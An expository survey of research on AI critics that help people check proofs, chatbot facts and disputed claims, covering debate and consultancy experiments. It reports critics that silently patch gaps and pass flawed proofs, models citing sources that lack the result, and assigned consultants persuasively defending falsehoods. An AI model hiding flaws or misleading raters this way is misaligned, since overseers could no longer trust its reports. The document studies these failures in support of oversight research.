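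The critic worked very well as a training signal. DeepSeek's model wrote and revised proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the model ran out of attempts. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs and gave them 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human scored 90.

Longer proofs pose another difficulty, because a step on page 30 may depend on a condition from page 4. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, which a critic then checks one at a time. Each block lists what it assumes, what it concludes and why. In one olympiad solution, an early block showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later block took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies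 the first condition and not the second. The critic caught this error when it had the two statements side by side.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 of the First Proof solutions, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with the method, the critic found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its reports were correct. A critic that read the original text found 54%, and 76% of its reports were correct. Recall rose without the usual loss of precision, although the difference is about three errors.

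The researchers kept only solutions that all referees agreed on, which removes most of the disputes about how much detail a proof needs. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, a smaller model using the same method found only roughly 60% of the known errors, even after eight runs. It had found about 90% of errors in competition proofs.

### How closely critics match expert graders

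For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges graded 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges separately graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time, by the same calculation as for the summary raters.

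The best critic, GPT-5, matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, or 90.8% when five of its verdicts were combined by vote. After the same correction for the judges' own mistakes, 89.3% corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%, so GPT-5 was roughly as good as one of these judges. Weaker models were far behind. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, slightly worse than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

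The human error rate is probably higher than 5%, because the calculation counts both judges as right when they agree, even if they overlooked the same error. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which is also the kind of mistake that critiques should help with most.

Models had more trouble judging their own proofs. o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and between 84.8% and 87.8% of those by three other models. A developer who uses the same model as author and critic can expect it to miss some of its own characteristic mistakes.

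Naik and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and the wording of its instructions affect how well it judges proofs. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%. Scores averaged over three sets of instructions ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

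The prompt mattered about as much as the model. Requiring a strict check of every step made GPT-5.2 start rejecting correct proofs, which lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking step by step may overlook a part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap elsewhere. Rewriting the proof in blocks is meant to avoid this by giving the critic the relevant assumptions with each step.

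They also examined how judges come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the model repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. In other cases it detects a gap, fills it with its own justification, and passes the proof without mentioning the gap. The second behavior is a serious fault in a critic because the rater never learns about the gap, though it is understandable, since readers who know the subject fill gaps all the time.

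One of their remedies uses this habit by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With a set of 12 such prompts, a small model found nearly all of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. But some of these prompts led it to reject more than a third of the correct proofs. The researchers then combined the verdicts from a new set of prompts, accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 were favourable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

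A rater has no such voting rule. A rater who saw every objection from 12 suspicious critics would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, which takes the same mathematical skill as reading the proof.

### Where critics failed on research mathematics

Research proofs are harder to check, partly because of how models write them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the models' solutions often spelled out routine steps and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who checks only a few steps will therefore mostly see careful work. The models also sometimes wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

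Models also rarely admit that they are stuck. In the Open Proof Corpus, they did so in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found the same on research-level problems. Its graders agreed about 90% of the time on how much progress a solution had made, but less consistently on which kinds of error and insight it contained. Graders can therefore agree on a verdict but disagree on what the critique should say.

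ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one of the systems in the First Proof test, has an author model write a proof and revise it in response to a critic. Both models are GPT-5.5 Pro. Before the system returns a proof as finished, a fresh copy of the critic, with no memory of earlier drafts, must also accept it. Referees passed its solutions to six of the ten problems, more than for any other system.

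The critic made two clear mistakes that would have misled a rater who followed it. On the eighth problem, it accepted a solution that referees rejected because a central technical claim had no proof and the cited papers didn't support it. On the third problem, it rejected every draft, although referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues questioned GPT-5.5 Pro in stages about the eighth problem. Given only the solution, the model partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was and called for minor revisions. It changed this to major revisions after seeing the human proof, and fully agreed with the referees only after reading their reports. A specialist who read a critique naming the weak step might have seen that most of the work was missing, but a rater without that knowledge would probably have accepted the recommendation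 of minor revisions.

The critic's memory of earlier drafts was another source of error. On the tenth problem, the critic that had followed the drafts accepted seven that the fresh critic rejected. The referees later found that solution incomplete as well. A critic seems to become too lenient after several rounds of having its objections answered.

A fresh critic doesn't help when author and critic misunderstand the question in the same way. Mathematicians reviewed ProofCouncil's work on 21 other research problems and found two cases where it had solved an easier problem than the one they posed. The steps were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the mistake.

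Models also had trouble with published papers. For *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) uploaded four economics papers containing errors that Toda had helped identify or correct. One was a much-cited 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole. Part of its proof shows that a certain quantity shrinks to zero and concludes that the interest rate must settle at a particular value, which doesn't follow.

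Every model initially endorsed the result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash defended it through several rounds of objections and stopped only when Toda uploaded the published correction. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did much better. It immediately raised several issues, but still described the result and its core logic as correct. When Toda asked about the faulty inference, the model agreed that it was unjustified and, after several more prompts, produced a counterexample with a complete proof. It had no web access, and its counterexample differed from the published one.

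In that exchange the person found the flaw and the model checked it, which is the reverse of critique assistance. It also required a person who already knew where to look. All four papers contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have accepted a mistaken objection to a sound proof just as readily.

ChatGPT Pro did find one error on the first prompt. A 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota assumes, in effect, that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The model gave the counterexample $\sin(\log(t+1))$, which keeps swinging between −1 and 1 but more and more slowly, so its jumps shrink toward zero. It then proved the original result correctly, and Toda considers its proof more elegant than the published correction. That correction had been public since 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

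These failures come from models available in May and June 2026, and newer systems write better proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports on the third First Proof test, from October, in which ProofCouncil passed nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. A blank page scored zero and a wrong solution could score below zero, so the organisers penalised wasting the reader's time. The problems and the scoring had changed since June, so the rise from six to nine is only a rough sign of progress, and it doesn't show how much better critics contributed.

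### Separating the search for errors from the check

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary accuracy is the wrong goal for a critic when models can produce candidate proofs faster than experts can read them. If only a few candidates are valid, a critic that rejects everything is highly accurate but useless. The paper proposes capping the share of valid proofs that a critic may wrongly reject, for example at 5%, and rejecting as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

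The number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one that gets through is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{p(1-m)},$$

where $p$ is the share of candidates that are valid, $r$ is the share of invalid candidates the critic rejects, and $m$ is the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are valid and the critic wrongly rejects 5 of them. If it also rejects 35.9% of the 900 invalid ones, experts read about 7.1 proofs for each valid one. If it rejects 58%, they read about 5.

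Those two rejection rates come from a test on First Proof problems with a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b. The lower rate came from asking the model for repeated verdicts on the whole solution and counting votes. Nie and colleagues got the higher rate by dividing the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists every error it suspects in each. The validator then judges each suspected error separately as substantial, minor or not real. One substantial error is enough to reject the solution.

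The case for this division rests on the common assumption that checking a proposed error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues compared how well the same model judged whole solutions and single proposed errors. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single errors. This directly supports the assumption, but only for models, and some proposed errors may simply have been easy to dismiss.

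Across three sets of problems, the method cut the number of invalid solutions that people would have to review by 46% on average, and by 57% with a specially trained validator. No people took part in these tests. The researchers knew which solutions were valid when they set the rejection thresholds, but someone using the method on new problems would have to estimate them from past cases. The researchers also used the method on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that it found mistakes in every one.

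The same division could help a rater who reads critiques. A proposer alone would produce a long list with many false alarms, and a validator could remove most of them before the rater saw the list. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does a similar job. However, the rater would also not see any real errors that the validator wrongly dismissed. The critic made a similar mistake in ProofCouncil's failure on the eighth problem, where it treated a serious gap as a minor one.

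### People judging proofs with a critic's help

No known controlled experiment has compared how people judge the same proofs with and without model critiques. The evidence on proofs is therefore about the critics themselves, and their effect on people who judge proofs with their help is unknown.

The Open Proof Corpus comes closest to testing critique assistance on written proofs. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that flagged possible gaps and missing steps. They told the model not to give a verdict, so this is a good example of critique assistance. The judges said the summaries made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors.

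The researchers worried about bias, so they compared o4-mini's verdicts with the judges' verdicts before and after the change. Agreement didn't change significantly, and they concluded that the summaries hadn't biased the grading. This is some evidence against heavy over-reliance on the summaries. But if the summaries had often alerted judges to real errors they would have missed, agreement with o4-mini should have risen too. The result is consistent with a small effect in either direction, or with a benefit and a harm that cancelled out. The mix of problems also changed during the project, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. For one set of experiments, in which o4-mini also selected the proofs, the researchers withheld the summaries as a precaution.

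Shao and colleagues similarly gave their human graders several analyses by the verifier to speed up labelling, but do not report measuring how this affected the grades.

A controlled experiment with expert judges would have to be even larger than one on summaries. A quarter fewer mistakes would raise accuracy only from 95% to about 96%, and to have an 80% chance of detecting that, the experiment would need roughly 4,200 gradings with critiques and 4,200 without, more than the whole corpus contains. A design that needs fewer gradings would plant one false step in each of a set of correct proofs, as OpenAI did with code, and count how many the judges find. The set should also include untouched proofs, since a critic that casts doubt on sound arguments could do as much harm as GPT-4 did with good summaries.

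### What Lean settles and what it leaves to readers

Mathematics has an alternative to critique that essays lack. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows. As Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains, a language model can easily produce an argument that sounds logical but isn't, while a proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step is justified. Lean would reject step 3 of the proof about multiples of 12, and a proof that Lean accepts doesn't need a critic to look for broken steps.

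People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose someone formalising the earlier claim types "12 divides $n$" instead of "12 divides $n^2$". It follows immediately that 6 divides $n$, and Lean accepts the proof, which is correct but proves a much easier theorem. Lean would not have caught ProofCouncil's two misread problems either. Comparing a formal statement with the intended one is usually far less work than checking a long proof, although in advanced subjects it can mean reading many definitions.

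Formalisation may also cover only part of a result. ProofCouncil made progress on a problem of Paul Erdős about the set

$$\left\{ \frac{a}{\gcd(a,b)} : a, b \in A \right\},$$

where $A$ contains $n$ positive whole numbers and $\gcd(a,b)$ is the largest number that divides both $a$ and $b$. The question is how few different values this set can have. ProofCouncil found that the minimum grows roughly like the square root of $n$. A model then translated the main parts of the argument into Lean, and the researchers checked by hand that the formal statements had the right meaning. Lean confirms the square-root growth. A sharper bound, $n^{1/2}e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some constant $C$, depended on the prose proof alone when Schmitt and colleagues described the work.

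A failed formal check is weak evidence that the mathematics is wrong. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Lean proofs of two specialised theorems about numerical methods. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified proof on every attempt when the formal statement was well formed, but failed when the statement was incompatible with the installed version of Lean. A rater who saw only the failure couldn't tell whether the theorem was false or had been badly translated into Lean. A sound critique would at least identify which step was wrong and explain why.

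Many proofs also exist only in prose. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack many of the definitions that modern research uses, so they regard their block-by-block critic as a complement to formal checking. Models are steadily doing more of the translation from prose into formal language, so a growing share of proofs should become formally checkable.

Even then, a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written explanation beside it is correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an AI-assisted system for grading research-level solutions that mix prose, computer algebra and Lean. Solutions that used both computer algebra and Lean came with correct written proofs more often than solutions that used only one of them. A person grading the written proof would still have to read it, but if Lean had confirmed the theorem, they would already know it was true.

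## Factual claims in chatbot answers: evidence helped where verdicts did not

Raters can often look up a factual claim, though no program can confirm it the way Lean confirms a proof. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether sentences from chatbot answers were accurate, and gave separate groups different parts of one assistant's output. Unlike the work on proofs, their study measured people's verdicts with and without help, and it can show which part mattered.

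The 1,918 sentences came from real answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct answer. The raters being tested came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, and DeepMind didn't select them for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web, so the unassisted baseline is a person with a search engine.

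### What the assistant produced

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It worked through each sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material supporting or contradicting each claim.
3. It selected short quotations. A program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results.
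4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

DeepMind ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence. An average of about 33 runs had a valid format, and the most common verdict among them became the assistant's verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. A confidence of 62% means that about 20 of 33 valid runs agreed with the assistant's verdict and 13 reached the other.

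### Why the main test used 280 sentences

The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater. As with the exam questions, people could therefore have improved their scores just by copying it.

Jain and colleagues looked for sentences where people still had something to add. They accepted the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62%, which left 280 sentences. On these, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for these sentences raised accuracy on the full set by

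$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the assistant could help people rate these 280 sentences. This was a demanding test because the assistant was less accurate than an average rater working alone, so anyone who copied all its verdicts would have done worse than that rater.

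### What each group saw

One group worked without help, and nine groups saw different displays. Some saw only the search results. Others also saw some combination of the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence score, and one group saw a one-round debate. All the displays carried warnings that the information could be misleading.

Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the statistical results and fits the breakdown below.) Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3% and cut wrong verdicts by about 18%. No other display produced a statistically significant gain. Raters who saw search results alone reached 68.7%, so selecting quotations seems to have mattered more than searching.

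The extra time raters spent doesn't easily explain the gain. Every display slowed them down, but those who saw only search results took the longest and barely improved.

The evidence for the gain from quotations is fairly weak. If the quotations had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a probability below about 0.6%. The quotations also didn't do significantly better than most of the other displays. There is much stronger evidence that some displays did harm when the assistant was wrong.

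### How help and harm cancel out

The table separates the 280 sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right. Raters in the first two groups didn't see that verdict.

| Raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

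The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences and wrong on 39.5%, so the overall accuracy with quotations is

$$0.605 \times 79.3 + 0.395 \times 64.0 = 73.3.$$

Running the same calculation backwards gives the 45% in the last row. Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by nearly 15 points where the assistant was right, which added 8.9 points to overall accuracy. They lowered accuracy by more than 16 points where it was wrong, which subtracted 6.5 points overall. The net gain was about 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

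Raters shown only the quotations gained just eight points where the assistant was right, but they did no worse where it was wrong. The rise there, from 61.5% to 64.0%, was within the noise. The assistant can reach a wrong verdict by misreading a sound quotation, and a rater who sees only the quotation may read it correctly.

Where the assistant was wrong, its verdict significantly lowered raters' accuracy only when shown with reasoning or a confidence score. Accuracy was also lower with a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Raters may find a bare verdict easier to ignore than one with an argument.

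The best display therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would work better than quotations alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But people add little on those sentences, because the assistant is more accurate than they are.

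### What happened once raters had practice

In a later wave, DeepMind opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. Many had practised on this task or on similar ones for other teams, and the average unassisted rater scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 hard sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. This gain was slightly larger than the one earlier raters got from quotations, although some of it may have come from better raters choosing to return.

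Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters evidently hadn't learned from experience with the task when to ignore the assistant.

This also affects the paper's best result. Jain and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy on the full set when people with quotations judged the hard sentences, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people did. But the unassisted raters came from the first wave, while the assisted raters came from a later run that was open to earlier participants. When both groups worked at the same time in the last wave, accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without, so most of the two-point advantage probably came from practice.

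Paying raters more for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. DeepMind offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences the assistant had got wrong, unassisted raters scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters, with or without the bonus. With the bonus, the advantage of seeing quotations over having no help shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

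*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, also found no consistent benefit from paying for performance. Its 2,784 participants checked a model's suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they reported. Attitudes mattered more than pay, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. A rating form that requires a written justification for every flaw could therefore discourage raters from reporting them. A critique with ready-made wording would reduce that effort only for the flaws the critic had found.

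### Comments that a rater can check

The display with reasoning and verdicts is closer to a critique than the quotations alone, which don't point out errors. The results suggest that a critic should give the rater something to check, and that adding a persuasive conclusion can undo the benefit.

A sample output in the DeepMind paper illustrates the difference. The sentence under review claims that strawberries provide a significant part of the recommended daily amount of vitamin C. The assistant rates this "accurate" with 95% confidence, and its summary states that 100 grams contain 58.8 mg and that an adult needs 40 mg a day. But according to one of the quotations, fresh strawberries generally contain between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams. At the low end, 100 grams would provide an eighth of the daily requirement. The sentence may still be fair, but only a rater who reads the quotations can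 see that the sources give different figures.

The same applies to critiques of other prose. A rater can check "The 2025 report gives 41%, and the answer says 36%" by comparing the two numbers, provided that the critic supplies the passage. A rater who reads only "This figure is out of date" has to trust the critic, much as raters do when CriticGPT raises a false alarm about a library they don't know.

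Supporting quotations didn't help raters find more flaws in the 2022 summaries, but those raters already had the whole source. A fact-checker has to find the relevant passage on the web, so a good quotation saves much more work.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, also compared source passages with explanations. They gave 162 people answers that a model had extracted from three popular science articles. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw a model's explanation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

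| People saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 81% | about 84% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 41% | about 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, but people with explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as people with paragraphs. The explanation group made up for most of this by accepting nearly all the right answers.

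The explanations were at an unfair disadvantage because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer. For some wrong answers it argued against the answer anyway, but a critic told to look for flaws would presumably have done so more often. People who saw the three paragraphs rejected more right answers than people who had the whole article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer.

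Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw a model's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents one click away. Half the verdicts were wrong. People followed the wrong verdicts about 36% of the time, and adding an explanation did not significantly change that rate.

The documents may have protected them. Almost everyone opened at least one, but only 55% to 57% of people with explanations opened all of them, compared with 83% of those without. The task also encouraged caution, because people chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. DeepMind's raters had quotations beside the reasoning and still over-relied on it, so making evidence available is probably not enough unless people use it.

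### From single sentences to whole answers

DeepMind tested single sentences because reliable labels were easier to collect for them. Raters who produce training data usually judge whole answers, where small error rates add up. A rater who judges each sentence correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of judging every sentence in a 20-sentence answer correctly. Checking sentences one by one also misses omissions, which were a common flaw in the summaries.

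*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind study, reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and longer material such as whole conversations and records of AI agents at work. One form of help offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Another split the task into smaller questions, most of which the model had already answered.

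Groups of three raters voted on each item, and the researchers compared the votes with the answers of a model working alone. Where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups shown the possible answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Where Sonnet was right, the assisted groups did 7.3 points better. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, so the overall change was

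$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8 \text{ points}.$$

Splitting the task into smaller questions, with Google's Gemini as the assistant, produced a similar pattern but a small overall gain of two points. Both kinds of help made people worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. Unassisted groups judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for groups shown possible answers and 84.9% for groups given smaller questions.

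These comparisons are less secure than DeepMind's because the available records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, even on factual questions where the models could do so when working alone. That may help explain why showing possible answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points. Shi and colleagues consider evidence without a verdict promising but did not test it.

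Specialists checked claims much more accurately when models challenged their judgements with evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level training check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others and planted errors in four fifths of the test claims. Working alone, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of the test claims.

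AI agents then checked the same claims. Whenever an agent disagreed with the current verdict, it had to submit its own verdict with reasons and evidence, and a specialist decided which case was stronger. Four rounds with increasingly capable agents raised accuracy on the test claims to 90.9%, removing about three quarters of the original mistakes.

The specialists saw the agents' verdicts only after recording their own, and they had the expertise to assess the evidence. Either difference could explain why they did so much better than DeepMind's raters. They also returned to disputed claims over several rounds, so extra time may account for part of the gain. Although the agents read the whole report for context, the specialists judged it one sentence at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have rated the whole report more accurately.

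## Disputed claims: critiques from two opposed sides

A single critique is especially hard to judge when people dispute the claim, because a fluent critic can object to almost any argument. Suppose an essay argues that a city should close its centre to cars. A critic might say that it overlooks disabled residents and relies on examples from cities with better public transport. Both objections could apply to an excellent essay, and a rater who reads only the critique doesn't know how the writer would answer them.

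Raters can't rely on false arguments sounding weaker. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models argued for falsehoods as persuasively as for truths when people had little confidence in their own answers. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Researchers have therefore tested whether it helps to let the judge question the model, or to let a second model reply.

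### How consultancy and debate work

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers to a question. Each states its case and criticises the other's, usually over several rounds. A judge who knows less than the models then picks an answer. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Consultancy uses one model. The experimenters assign it an answer, which is correct half the time, and it argues for that answer while the judge asks questions.

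An ordinary critic is free to find no flaws, whereas a consultant has to defend its assigned answer even if it is false. However, the judge can question the consultant, while a rater can't question a written critique. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose bad criticism. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compare debate to a model criticising its own answer, then criticising those critiques, and so on. But one debater must always attack the correct answer, so the judge is certain to read some misleading criticism.

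Michael and colleagues deliberately designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, and a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping judges, so a better test is whether judges do better with debate than alone.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested both procedures on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking airborne germs. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles, so each had a known answer.

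Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They marked a claim true or false, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and answered again. They could ask questions between rounds, and the models had sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each procedure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
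|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate removed about 19% of the judges' mistakes (6.9/36.8). Rahman and colleagues report that the benefit was largest for people with mainstream views, because debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points in that group and by only 4.7 in the other. But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The margins differ because consultancy seems to have lowered accuracy in the mainstream group and raised it in the other. This difference between the groups may be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for each person judging several claims.

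Judges' confidence in their first answer may have mattered more than which side they were on. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence.

The consultancy average combines two large, opposite effects. Combining the published subgroups shows that judges' accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.9% when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 60.9% to 37.4% when it argued for a falsehood. Honest consultants were somewhat more persuasive. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while dishonest ones persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. But help and harm still cancelled out, much as they did when DeepMind's fact-checkers saw a model's reasoning and verdicts.

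These figures also show how reliable a single adviser would have to be to match debate. If it is right with probability $p$ and the two effects stay the same, it raises accuracy by as much as debate when

$$22.0p - 23.5(1-p) = 6.9, \quad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.67.$$

A model that is right about four fifths of the time might then help these judges more by arguing only for its own answer. But this estimate is optimistic, because the model's errors would mostly be on the harder claims, where judges are less able to notice them.

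Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

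No group saw the sources without the arguments, so some of the gain from debate may have come from the evidence the debaters cited.

### Claims about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded research into them and then concluded they weren't viable. One debater pointed out that Concorde was already flying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

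Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and had no source documents to quote. Each judge saw one debate or consultancy and was told not to look anything up.

Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

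The 16-point gain probably overstates what debate does, because this group happened to start well below 50%. Random guessing would have raised its accuracy too, and with so few people, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which removes about a fifth of their mistakes. This is close to the result for COVID-19 claims, although the subjects and the debating models were different.

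Prior beliefs mattered here too. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked people a broader question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. In the main group, debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who had answered the broader question correctly, and from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half, among those who had answered it incorrectly. Debate therefore removed 22% of the mistakes among people who started with a correct belief and 31% among those who started with a false one.

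The researchers wrote the claims without having specialists verify them, which weakens the test. They also told debaters to stay consistent with the broader belief, so the dishonest debater sometimes had to deny well-known facts, which may have made it easier to beat.

Debate was less reliable with models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from about 85% to 79%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant. The stronger models already had most of the facts, so debate added little. Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result with GPT-4o, which scored 78.5% after debates when they gave it the background and beliefs of their human judges, who scored 70.1%. A developer who tests a form of assistance only on model judges could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect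 on people.

### Earlier experiments with short stories

The first experiments with people used hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, and human writers supplied the arguments.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for a right answer and a wrong answer to each question, with short quotations from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They were more accurate with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

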